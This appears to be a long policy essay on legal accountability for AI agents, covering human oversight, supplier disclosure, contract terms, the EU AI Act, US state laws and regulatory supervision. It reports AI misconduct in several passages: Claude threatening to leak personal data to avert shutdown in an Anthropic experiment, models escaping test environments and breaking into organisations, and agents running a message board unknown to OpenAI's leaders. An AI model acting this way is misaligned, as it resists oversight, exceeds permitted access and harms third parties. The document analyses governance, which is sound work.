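In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned that a human supervisor can serve mainly to absorb blame. The term comes from the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest worker is blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control of the plane. Many accounts focused on the pilots' errors, but automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at that height.

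In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. American accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber for cutting the number of people in each test car from two to one and for doing too little to counter the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

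If the bank had required approval for closures, one of its clerks could easily have ended up in that position. The clerk would have had five minutes a file, a manager who wanted the backlog gone and an agent whose explanations all sounded plausible. The clerk's name would be in the log beside every wrongful closure. The Senior Managers regime counters this by making someone with power over staffing and targets answerable, but that person can still argue that having a clerk approve each closure was a reasonable step.

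Defenders of human oversight reply that it fails when firms do it badly. Mills writes that a firm has to do more than say a person is "in the loop", and must decide what that person should do, what information they receive, when they can intervene, and how it records their objections. Mitchell and colleagues want firms to rotate staff between tasks, preserve their skills and train them to recognise fatigue. They also want developers to build in pauses that make people think before they approve an action.

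The evidence partly supports this reply. Time appears to help, since the people who found hidden defects spent almost twice as long on them. Feedback may also help. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, the share of defects they caught rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of the increase. More information about the agent's own process helped much less. Authority matters because a supervisor who notices a problem must also be willing to act on it. Participants interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and a clerk at the bank might likewise hesitate to reopen claims the manager wants closed.

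A firm can test how well its supervisors catch mistakes. Airports test their security staff by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. A bank whose clerks approve an agent's account closures could add closures it knows are wrongful to their queue and count how many they catch. If they caught one in seven, the bank would know that their approval offered customers little protection, and a senior manager who let the agent run anyway would struggle to argue that relying on that approval was a reasonable step.

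## Does knowledge of risks reach the firms that use agents?

A bank is unlikely to test its AI agents for a weakness it has never heard of. The case for involving suppliers rests on the assumption that a bank could manage its agents if the companies behind them told it enough. But Reed and colleagues point out that a supplier may keep a risk secret or be unaware of it, and that some risks appear only when several companies' products work together.

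### How far each company can see

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of "many hands", in which it is hard to hold any one person responsible for what a computer system does because many people built it. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that cloud computing has made this harder. Companies used to buy components and build them into a finished product. Now each supplier keeps control of its component and sells access to it as a running service. Even a home thermostat may depend on a national weather service, which takes readings from thermometers owned by others.

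A company in such a chain usually knows the businesses it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which it can't see. The invented bank knows the integrator that sold it the dispute product and may know whose model is inside. It probably doesn't know who labelled the model's training data or whose computers run the identity check. Researchers know little more, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says the evidence on how these organisations are connected is underdeveloped.

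Developers also can't see most of the ways their customers use a model. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that often nobody knows enough about both how a system is made and how it is used to assess its risks reliably, and that regulation based on risk management is arguably unsuitable for these services. This conclusion is too strong for cases where a crude cap would be enough, but it is more persuasive when the bank needs to know which claims the agent gets wrong.

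The chain of companies behind an AI system can change each time the system runs. For example, software that detects a face in a video may send the image to another company's recognition service, which may then trigger a third company's alert. An agent chooses its own tools, so nobody may have a full list of the companies behind a decision until the agent has made it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the information gaps between developers, integrators and the firms that use them.

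The EU's Court of Justice has held that several organisations can be controllers of the same personal data, and that each is generally responsible only for the stages of processing it influences. Cobbe and colleagues welcome this, but point out that AI suppliers tend to describe themselves in contracts as processors, which act on a customer's instructions and have fewer duties. The court looks at the facts rather than the label, but only if a regulator or claimant challenges the label.

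### What developers disclose about safety

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents to find out what their developers make public. They began with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that could pursue a broad goal with little supervision and use tools to change things outside the conversation. Twelve were chat products, five worked mainly through a web browser, and 13 were platforms on which businesses set up their own agents.

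Seven specialists filled in 45 fields for each agent, covering the product, the company, the technology, user control, interaction with other software, and safety. They used only public information and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

The researchers found no information for 17% of all fields and 56% of the safety fields. The eight safety fields cover guardrails, isolation from other systems, the types of risk tested, internal results, outside testing, performance benchmarks, schemes for reporting flaws, and known incidents. The gap was widest for business platforms, the type a bank would be most likely to buy, where 66% of the safety fields were empty, compared with 44% for chat products.

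Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Some developers had published tests of the underlying model, but an agent's safety also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. The index's *Further Details* page lists 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, and only four of them came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself. OpenAI made two of the four, and Anthropic and Google made one each.

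Business platforms tend to publish security certificates. HubSpot, whose Breeze agents work on companies' customer records, reports that an outside firm has tested its system's security by trying to break in, but it doesn't publish the method or the results. Such a certificate is useful to a bank worried about stolen data, but it doesn't show how often an agent wrongly closes a valid claim.

The index is strong evidence about public disclosure at the end of 2025, but weaker evidence about what customers know, because a supplier may show test results to a bank that signs a confidentiality agreement. The index also excludes agents built for a single field, so it would have left out the bank's dispute product. A blank entry may mean that a company tested its agent but did not publish the results, or that it never ran the test. A duty to disclose would make the results public only in the first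 case.

### Risks that no supplier knows about

Anthropic did not learn that its models had broken into three real organisations until it searched its records after the attack on Hugging Face. If a leading developer can overlook such events in its own tests, smaller suppliers will overlook subtler ones. Reed and colleagues point out that integrators adapt the model to the setting where the harm occurs, yet are often smaller and less technically capable than developers.

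Risks that come from a combination of products are even harder to find. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of how system prompts can bias a model, observes that each organisation in the chain can add its own standing instructions and can see only those. Suppose the developer tells the model to finish tasks without unnecessary questions, the integrator tells it to keep few files open, and the bank tells it to cut the backlog. Nobody has read all three instructions, which are each sensible but together encourage the agent to close claims without asking anyone.

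Testing each product separately won't reveal this. Cobbe and colleagues warn that statistical guarantees about individual components may no longer hold once someone connects the components. When the system fails, the customer may not be able to tell where the fault began. Jenkins and colleagues add that another company may hold the logs needed to find out, and that one bad search result early in a task can distort later steps.

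The integrator could look for such risks by running the whole system on the bank's old claims with the manager's actual instruction. But the bank would then have to share information too, and it may be reluctant to tell a supplier that it has a large backlog of fraud claims.

### What suppliers promise in their contracts

Contracts could fill some of these gaps. If a supplier warrants that its agent closes fewer than one valid claim in a thousand, the bank learns about that risk and can sue if the warranty is false. However, standard terms mostly disclaim such warranties.

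*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examines the public terms of 86 products, collected between January and May 2025. The products came from a venture capital firm's list of the most visited products and a law firm's list of those its clients cared about.

| Term | Products, out of 86 |
|---|---|
| Excludes or limits warranties | 84 |
| Allows only the provider to change the terms | 76 |
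| Requires the user to indemnify the provider, which means covering its losses from certain claims | 75 |
| Rules out negligence claims against the provider | 73 |
| Cancels earlier promises and statements | 58 |

Most of the terms also cap damages. Under the clause that cancels earlier promises, a salesperson's assurance that an agent is safe may no longer count once the customer accepts the terms. Of the 75 products that require an indemnity, 60 have terms that let the supplier demand it for losses arising simply from use of the service. A customer may therefore have to cover the supplier's losses from a weakness that only the supplier could have known about.

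Some of these clauses may be unenforceable. Where English law governs a contract, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 allows a court to strike out unreasonable exclusions in a supplier's standard terms. But 92% of the products' terms specify which law applies, most commonly California's.

Other studies found the same pattern in smaller samples. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 policy documents for nine coding tools and found that providers consistently made users responsible for checking the results. Anthropic's consumer terms limited its total liability to the greater of $100 and the amount the user had paid. Treude argues that such terms treat whatever an agent does as the user's own act, however small the user's part in it. This made sense when a programmer read each suggestion before accepting it, but it makes less sense when an agent carries out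 a long series of changes by itself.

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) compared the terms of six generative AI services as of 6 November 2025. All six providers disclaimed warranties and reserved the right to change the service without notice, and none clearly described the features a customer was paying for. An unannounced change could invalidate the bank's earlier tests of the service.

Developers' early terms also gave little protection to businesses that built on their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing GPAIS Terms of Use* (2023) found that developers limited their liability to $200 or the amount the business had paid. Large companies now usually get a higher limit. According to the trade publication Reworked, the big enterprise providers typically cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees and exclude consequential losses, such as missed profits.

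Suppose the bank pays the integrator £50,000 a year, and reopening the claims and compensating customers for the delay costs £200,000. Under such a cap, the bank could recover at most a quarter of its costs, and the exclusion might reduce that further. Because its liability is limited, the supplier also has less reason to look for the fault before the bank does.

### What the EU AI Act makes developers pass on

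Article 53 of the EU AI Act, which took effect in August 2025, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their duties under the Act.

Annex XII sets the minimum contents of the documentation, including the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable uses, how it interacts with other software, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, its licence, and the type and origin of its training data. This information would help an integrator connect the model to a dispute system, but it probably wouldn't warn anyone about the instruction to cut the backlog. A developer writes one set of documents for thousands of possible uses, so any warning is likely to be as general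 as "the model may misinterpret instructions".

Annex XII doesn't list test results. Developers must record how they evaluated the model and the results in a separate file, which the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request. The information most useful to the bank may therefore be recorded but go only to a regulator that has no reason to consider card disputes.

Article 53 also gives the bank no right to the documents, because the developer owes them only to integrators, not to firms that buy a finished product. It protects trade secrets and exempts most free and open-source models. Integrators can learn more from developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. Those developers promise to provide the information an integrator requests and needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. But the integrator has to know what to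 ask. Gardhouse and colleagues think duties that rely on disclosure don't adequately deal with responsibility divided among many companies.

The Act does even less about the tools an agent uses. Its main roles apply to companies that supply or use AI, so the maker of an ordinary payment service or customer database has no such role, even though an agent can do a lot of damage with either. If the company behind the bank's identity check uses AI to compare faces with passport photos, it is the provider of an AI system. But it avoids the heaviest duties because the Act's high-risk list leaves out systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be.

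Article 25 does apply to tool suppliers when their product forms part of a high-risk system. They must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical help it needs. The rule exempts most free and open-source tools. The bank's agent is probably not high-risk, in which case the rule wouldn't apply to it.

This gap grows as agents gain access to more tools. Twenty of the 30 agents in the index support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. An agent can use it to reach a tool whose maker has no contract with the integrator and doesn't know that a bank depends on its product. Tool makers also limit their liability. *how vendors deflect liability for ai risk*, a collection of terms from the security company PromptArmor, quotes the software company Docker disclaiming liability for agents' actions whether or not they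 were "authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable".

### What the bank could find out

The bank would need different information from each of its three suppliers, and could realistically obtain only part of it.

| Supplier | What the bank would need | What it could probably obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests of how the model behaves when given a numerical target, and notice before the model changes | Public reports on the model's general abilities and limits, and perhaps dates for withdrawing old versions |
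| Integrator | The rate of wrongful closures on realistic claims, the standing instructions, full logs, and notice of any change of model or tool | Security certificates, a trial on the bank's own old claims, and logs if the contract provides for them |
| Identity-check company | The meaning of every error code, and how often checks fail at busy times | Technical manuals and a record of outages, perhaps only through the integrator |

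The bank would learn more from the trial than from any of the documents. It could give the agent 500 old claims, tell it to cut the backlog, and compare the agent's closures with the decisions its staff had made. The bank might discover the problem this way without knowing how the model was trained. The trial would have to include the live identity check, though, because a substitute that always worked would hide an error that appears only when the real service is busy.

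Better information would only partly enable user firms to manage their agents. A specific warning about numerical targets would have given the bank a reason to change its instruction or require approval for closures, but the next update could make that warning out of date. The bank would also need staff who understood the warning, and a small firm may not have them. A bank that never asked for a trial would still be at fault for that, despite these limits.

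### What large customers can negotiate

The terms that large banks obtain are mostly hidden from researchers because suppliers of enterprise products typically rely on private contracts. Newman and Sawicki excluded four such products for this reason. The best evidence comes from ordinary cloud services. Kuan Hon, Christopher Millard and Ian Walden interviewed suppliers, customers and lawyers for *Negotiating Cloud Contracts* (2012) and found that customers most often negotiated over liability, service levels, security, the supplier's right to change the service, and how to leave. Large customers and regulated firms had the strongest bargaining position. A bank buying an agent would want to negotiate the same points, but its supplier would find it much harder to promise what the agent will decide than to promise that a server will stay on.

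Suppliers offer business customers some protection that consumers don't get. Treude notes that OpenAI's enterprise terms include an indemnity for certain claims about what its models produce, unless the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features. This condition gives customers a good reason to leave safeguards on, but an indemnity against claims such as copyright infringement wouldn't cover wrongly closed disputes.

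A large bank could reasonably press for a higher cap on damages, access to logs, advance notice of changes and the right to keep using a tested version for some months. It has some leverage because nine of the 13 business platforms in the index let customers choose among models from different developers. But if the bank switched models, it would have to test the whole system again.

Protections that one bank obtains may not help other banks. If a large bank discovers in a trial that the agent closes valid claims, the integrator may correct the product for all its customers. But if the integrator only adds an approval step to that bank's version, the confidentiality agreement under which the bank received its information may also stop it from warning smaller banks.

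## Do current statutes cover AI agents?

If a bank can't learn enough from its suppliers by contract, a statute may still help, provided it covers the bank's agent. Legislators drafted most of the relevant laws before agents were widely used, and those laws classify AI by different criteria. The EU AI Act's rules depend mainly on what a system is for, those in new California and New York laws on how large its developer is, and those in online content law on who supplied the content.

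### Classifying the bank's agent

If the invented bank were in Dublin, the AI Act would apply. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The dispute agent easily fits this definition. Gardhouse and colleagues quote the European Commission's view that an agent is an AI system because it contains at least one general-purpose model and usually has an interface.

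Most of the AI Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs outside safety approval, such as a lift or a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas that include education, employment and access to essential services. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example of credit scoring that denies people a loan.

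In finance, Annex III covers systems that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, but excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Deciding whether a card payment was fraudulent is closer to that exclusion than to any of the covered uses. The dispute agent is therefore probably not high-risk, even though it can deny a pensioner a £400 refund.

The bank's customers would keep some protection. The bank must tell them when they are dealing with a chatbot. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that this rule kept its August 2026 start date when the EU postponed others. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, and usually lets that person ask for a human to intervene. But neither rule requires the integrator to test the agent before selling it.

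### What counts as an agent's purpose

Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A use outside that description is misuse, which doesn't by itself make a system high-risk, even if the provider could have foreseen it. This seemed to let the provider of a general-purpose agent avoid the heaviest duties by leaving high-risk uses out of the description.

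The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would make it much harder for providers to avoid high-risk classification. If a provider presents a system as suitable for many tasks and doesn't consistently exclude the high-risk ones, the Commission would treat its purpose as including them. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't help if the advertising promotes the excluded uses. DLA Piper (2026) describes this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

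The draft also covers agents that feed information to other systems. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026), the Commission would classify an agent and the systems it feeds as a single system. Arthur Cox explains that adding a human reviewer does not change the classification, because the system's purpose stays the same.

| Product | Likely classification |
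|---|---|
| The integrator's card-dispute agent | Not high-risk |
| The same agent, sold for assessing loan applicants | High-risk |
| The dispute agent, when its findings feed a system that assesses loan applicants | High-risk, as part of the combined system |
| A general office agent advertised for any business task | High-risk, unless its provider consistently excludes such uses |
| A general office agent whose provider does exclude them, but which the bank adapts to assess loans | High-risk, with the bank as its provider |

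The Act could apply its heaviest duties to an office agent that mostly drafts emails, yet it applies almost none to the specialised agent that closed 1,200 valid claims.

The Commission consulted on the draft until 23 June 2026, with a final version to follow, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Even the final guidelines would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

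### When the agent chooses its own tasks

Regulating software by its purpose is sensible for most products. The danger of a scoring program, for example, depends on what a lender does with the score, and an inspector can read the manual before anyone is harmed. This approach works less well when the product chooses its own intermediate tasks. A hotel manager might tell an office agent to "find cover for August", and the agent might search the inbox for old job applications, rank the candidates and reject some of them. Ranking job applicants is on the Annex III list, but the manager never asked for it and the provider may never have mentioned recruitment. The agent's classification would then depend on how its provider had described it months earlier.

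Osmond and Jego consider this reliance on a fixed purpose the Act's fundamental flaw. They argue that an agent's steps vary so much that its original developer can't foresee any of them. That goes too far, since a developer can easily foresee that an agent with access to a manager's inbox will come across job applications. Classifying a general-purpose agent is difficult because the provider has to do it before selling the agent, when it can foresee almost every kind of use but be certain of few.

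They also argue that the Act's separation of provider and deployer breaks down when a firm builds its own agent from a freely available model. But under the Act, a firm that builds an agent and uses it under its own name is the provider of that system, whoever trained the model. A small firm may not realise that it has taken on this role.

Reed and colleagues argue that the Act covers both too much and too little. Its detailed requirements may suit credit scoring but not content moderation, and it does not cover risks that nobody anticipated in 2024. Legislators partly addressed this by requiring the Commission to review Annex III every year and allowing it to add uses without a new law, though only within the eight existing areas. Payment disputes might fit under essential services if the Commission judged them dangerous enough.

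AI uses were hard to classify even before agents were common. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, examined 106 business uses of AI. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as lower-risk, but could not clearly classify nearly 40%. The true share of high-risk uses could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The institute used drafts of the Act, before legislators added exceptions for minor tasks and before the Commission wrote its guidelines, so the share of unclear cases may be smaller now. But each use in the study was a single known application, which should be easier to classify than an agent that can take on several.

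### How accurate an agent must be

If the dispute agent were high-risk, Article 15 would require it to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout its life. The integrator would have to state its accuracy in the instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues object that an agent's work often has no correct answer. Their objection is strongest for tasks such as allocating limited housing assistance, where the agent has to balance efficiency, fairness and local policy.

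Accuracy is easier to measure for card disputes, because the refund rules make most claims either valid or invalid. The integrator could run the agent on 10,000 old claims and report an accuracy of 97%. But the 300 errors might be refunds to fraudsters, which cost the bank money, or valid claims that the agent closed, which cost customers money. The figure might also hold only for the instruction used in the test. If the agent was told to decide each claim on its evidence, it could do far worse when told to cut the backlog. Reporting the two kinds of error separately and under several instructions would be more useful, but Article 15 doesn't specify this.

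The consistency requirement adds little, because testers usually measure consistency by how much accuracy or robustness varies over time. Robustness concerns how a system behaves when conditions change, for example when the bank's identity check stops working. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act interprets robustness too narrowly. The Act focuses on technical faults, for which it suggests backups and fail-safe plans, and on biased outputs that feed into later decisions.

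An agent can do harm without any such fault. Gardhouse and colleagues cite German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms learned to keep margins high at drivers' expense. They also describe an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude a broad goal and access to a fictional company's emails. Claude learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Backups would not have prevented either result.

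Article 9 partly compensates for this. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify and manage risks throughout the system's life, so the integrator would have to keep looking for failures such as wrongful closures. However, it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. The integrator might argue that it can't control a manager's careless instruction. The bank could answer that an approval step is part of the design and would have made the instruction much less dangerous.

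### Duties that have not yet begun

The Act leaves the details of these requirements to technical standards, most of which are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest.

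The missing standards were one of the reasons the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for Annex III uses will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Clancy reports that European banks welcomed the delay, and it is reasonable for a company to want to know what "appropriate" accuracy means before it has to prove it. But until December 2027, a bank can use an agent to assess loan applicants without the Act requiring the provider to meet any of these standards.

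The duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems has also moved to the same dates, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Some deployers, including banks that assess borrowers' creditworthiness, will also have to assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. The Commission is taking comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

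The Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when its rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. An agent whose developer replaces its model every few months might soon lose this exemption, or might keep it for years if courts treat each replacement as routine maintenance.

### What the Code of Practice adds on loss of control

The Act's rules for general-purpose models are already in force. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties depend on the model, not on what an agent does with it. The dispute agent could therefore fall outside the high-risk category even if its model carried the strictest duties. If it ran on a small model, neither the strictest duties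 nor the high-risk rules would apply.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Every signatory with such a model must assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which a model's behaviour escapes effective human oversight. Signatories must test the model with tools and scaffolding as well as in conversation, look for unexpected behaviour, and consider whether the model might collude with other AI systems. If the risk is unacceptable after allowing for uncertainty in the tests, they must restrict the model or hold it back.

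Gardhouse and colleagues consider this the Act's most significant response to agents that perform badly. A developer might, for example, have to let an agent manage customer requests for a long period, change the conditions and watch for unintended actions. The bank needed its suppliers to run a test like that. But Gardhouse and colleagues think the Code's safeguards work better against a single harmful request than against an agent that gradually adopts a bad strategy. The Code also concerns dangers to society at large, so a developer could follow it fully without testing its model on a queue of card disputes.

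One part of the Code addresses a failure at OpenAI, where staff noticed the agents' message board but the leaders responsible for responding didn't know about it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign four responsibilities within the company: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The people assigned these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, computing power and information. If OpenAI had met this standard in practice, someone with the authority to stop the tests should have learned about the board.

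Sources disagree about how much legal protection a developer gains by signing the Code. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code creates a presumption that the developer complies with the Act. The European Parliament briefing says that only harmonised standards create that presumption, and the wording of the Act supports the briefing. Developers may rely on the Code to show that they comply, but a regulator doesn't have to presume that they do. Developers that don't sign, such as Meta, which refused in 2025, still have to obey the Act.

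### Incidents before a model reaches the market

In September 2026, after agents had escaped from several companies' tests, a Commission spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) sets out the Commission's argument. The developer of an advanced model must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of the model's "large pre-training run until its retirement". Since August, the Commission's AI Office has also been able to ask a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

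The main doubt is whether the Act covers unreleased models. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around "placing on the market" and "putting into service". A developer can't withdraw an unreleased model from the market. Article 2 of the Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model's release. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, whereas OpenAI had planned an isolated test and its agents got out.

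The Commission has some support in the text. Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat everything a developer builds from one large training run as the same model, so an unreleased version could carry the same duties as a version already on sale. This argument might cover some of the models that attacked Hugging Face, but it would be weaker for an entirely new model that its developer used only internally.

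The Commission is already acting as if the Act covers such incidents. It has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a code-sharing service. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. No court has yet decided whether the Commission's reading of the Act is correct.

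Even a clear power for regulators to remove a model may not prevent the next incident. Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can say it has shut down the model and is using another. Pandit wants regulators to clarify what preventive measures they could require, such as restricting a model's internet access until its developer has solved the safety problem.

### California and New York

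California's and New York's laws apply according to the developer's size, so they avoid the problem of classifying uses. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators revised to resemble SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares the main rules for large developers with the EU's rules on systemic risk.

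| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ calculations | 10²⁶ calculations | 10²⁶ calculations |
| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

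A developer can tell from its accounts and training records whether it meets these thresholds. Both states require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. California's law also expressly covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from that use.

But California defines a reportable incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there is no sign that the attack on Hugging Face hurt anyone. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. California's lawsuit over the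 attack relies on older, more general laws instead.

Neither state's law would help the bank's customers. Developer size is a reasonable guide to who might build a catastrophically dangerous model, but an agent that runs on a small developer's model can just as easily close valid claims. The integrator and the bank would have no duties under either law unless they also trained frontier models.

### Content that no user supplied

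Laws on online content can fail to cover an AI system for a different reason. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and the UK's Online Safety Act regulate platforms that make one user's content available to others, but an AI system built into a platform can produce content itself. Reed and colleagues say these laws have a business model built into them, so they stop fitting when the business changes.

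The DSA covers the storage of information that a user has provided. If a user types a short request and the platform's own AI produces a picture, it is unclear which of them provided the picture. Reed and colleagues cite an argument by Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer that the user and the platform create such content together, and that the DSA therefore does not cover it. This would not necessarily benefit the platform. The DSA protects platforms from liability for users' illegal content until they know about it, and a platform could lose that protection for content it helped to create.

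Reed and colleagues add that someone scrolling through an endless feed has not really requested what appears there. That argument is weaker, because the DSA's definition of hosting refers to a request by the user who provided the content, not the person who sees it.

For the UK's Act, they imagine a company that tells an agent to promote its business and lets it decide what to post, and ask whether a user has generated that content. Section 55 largely settles this by treating anything posted through an automated tool as the content of the user who applied the tool. The company would therefore be responsible as a user even if nobody there had read the post. A bot can also count as a user, unless the platform controls it, so the difficulty is mainly with AI that the platform provides.

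This problem arose with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the start of 2026, people used it to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images, many of which appeared on X, the social network that xAI also owned. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, began investigating X in January. According to Reed and colleagues, it could examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risk that users would encounter illegal AI-generated images. Its powers did not extend to the creation of such images by the standalone Grok service, so the investigation could not cover an image that Grok showed only to the person who requested it.

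Other laws filled part of the gap. The ICO began investigating how X and xAI had used people's personal data. The European Commission used the DSA to investigate whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform, a duty that applies only to the largest services. The Commission could do this without deciding whether the user or the chatbot had provided each image.

Governments also moved to change the law. In February 2026 the British government said it would extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots. The EU amended the AI Act to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect in December 2026, nearly a year after the images spread. It applies to the system that makes the image, so it doesn't matter who supplied the content. But it covers only these kinds of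 material, so if a platform's own AI wrote a fraudulent advertisement, a regulator relying on the DSA might still have to establish who had provided it.

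## Can regulators find and correct failures?

Even when a statute covers an AI agent, regulators can't act on a failure until they learn of it, and they mostly learn of it afterwards, from the firms themselves. According to Mills, firms in British finance usually interpret their obligations, gather evidence and submit reports, and supervisors compare the reports with their expectations and ask follow-up questions. When the same failure turns up at several firms, the regulator can publish guidance to help the rest avoid it.

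### Supervision after the event

This routine is slow compared with an agent. Firms send the FCA complaint figures every six months, so if the invented bank's bad weekend fell in January, the complaints might not appear in these figures until August. The bank must report a serious problem much sooner, but it has to notice the problem first. DRCF (2026) reports that firms see the same mismatch in their own controls and suggest releasing new capabilities in steps and monitoring them in real time.

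Firms' reports can also leave out the information supervisors most need. Reed and colleagues cite Ofcom's December 2025 review of the first risk assessments under the Online Safety Act, which found that many platforms had omitted important information about governance and had not clearly identified who was responsible for the assessment.

Even a complete report may not help other firms. If a clerk closes valid claims after misreading a rule, the regulator can warn other banks about that rule. Reed and colleagues think it will be hard to turn an agent's breaches into guidance because one breach is a poor predictor of the next. They are right about the causes of breaches, but less so about precautions against them. Another firm is unlikely to repeat Knight Capital's exact sequence of errors, but a limit that actually blocks orders would help any firm that trades by algorithm. A regulator could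 likewise tell every bank to cap claim closures, even if it doesn't know why one bank's agent closed 1,200 claims.

Checking a repair is harder, because the bank can't replay the weekend exactly. It has to test the repaired agent on many claims and count the failures. If it finds none in 300 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 100, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the bank would need to repeat them whenever the developer changed the model. Without such tests, a regulator who is told that the agent has been retrained learns very little about whether the repair worked.

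The FCA is trying to advise firms before a long record of failures builds up. In July 2026 it promised to publish examples of good and poor practice with AI later in the year. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that by November the FCA also planned regular updates on a webpage about agents. Such advice can reach firms quickly, though it rests on less evidence than guidance drawn from years of cases.

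### Incident reports and the missing link

The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A wrongly closed £150 claim probably wouldn't count as a serious incident, even if the dispute agent were high-risk.

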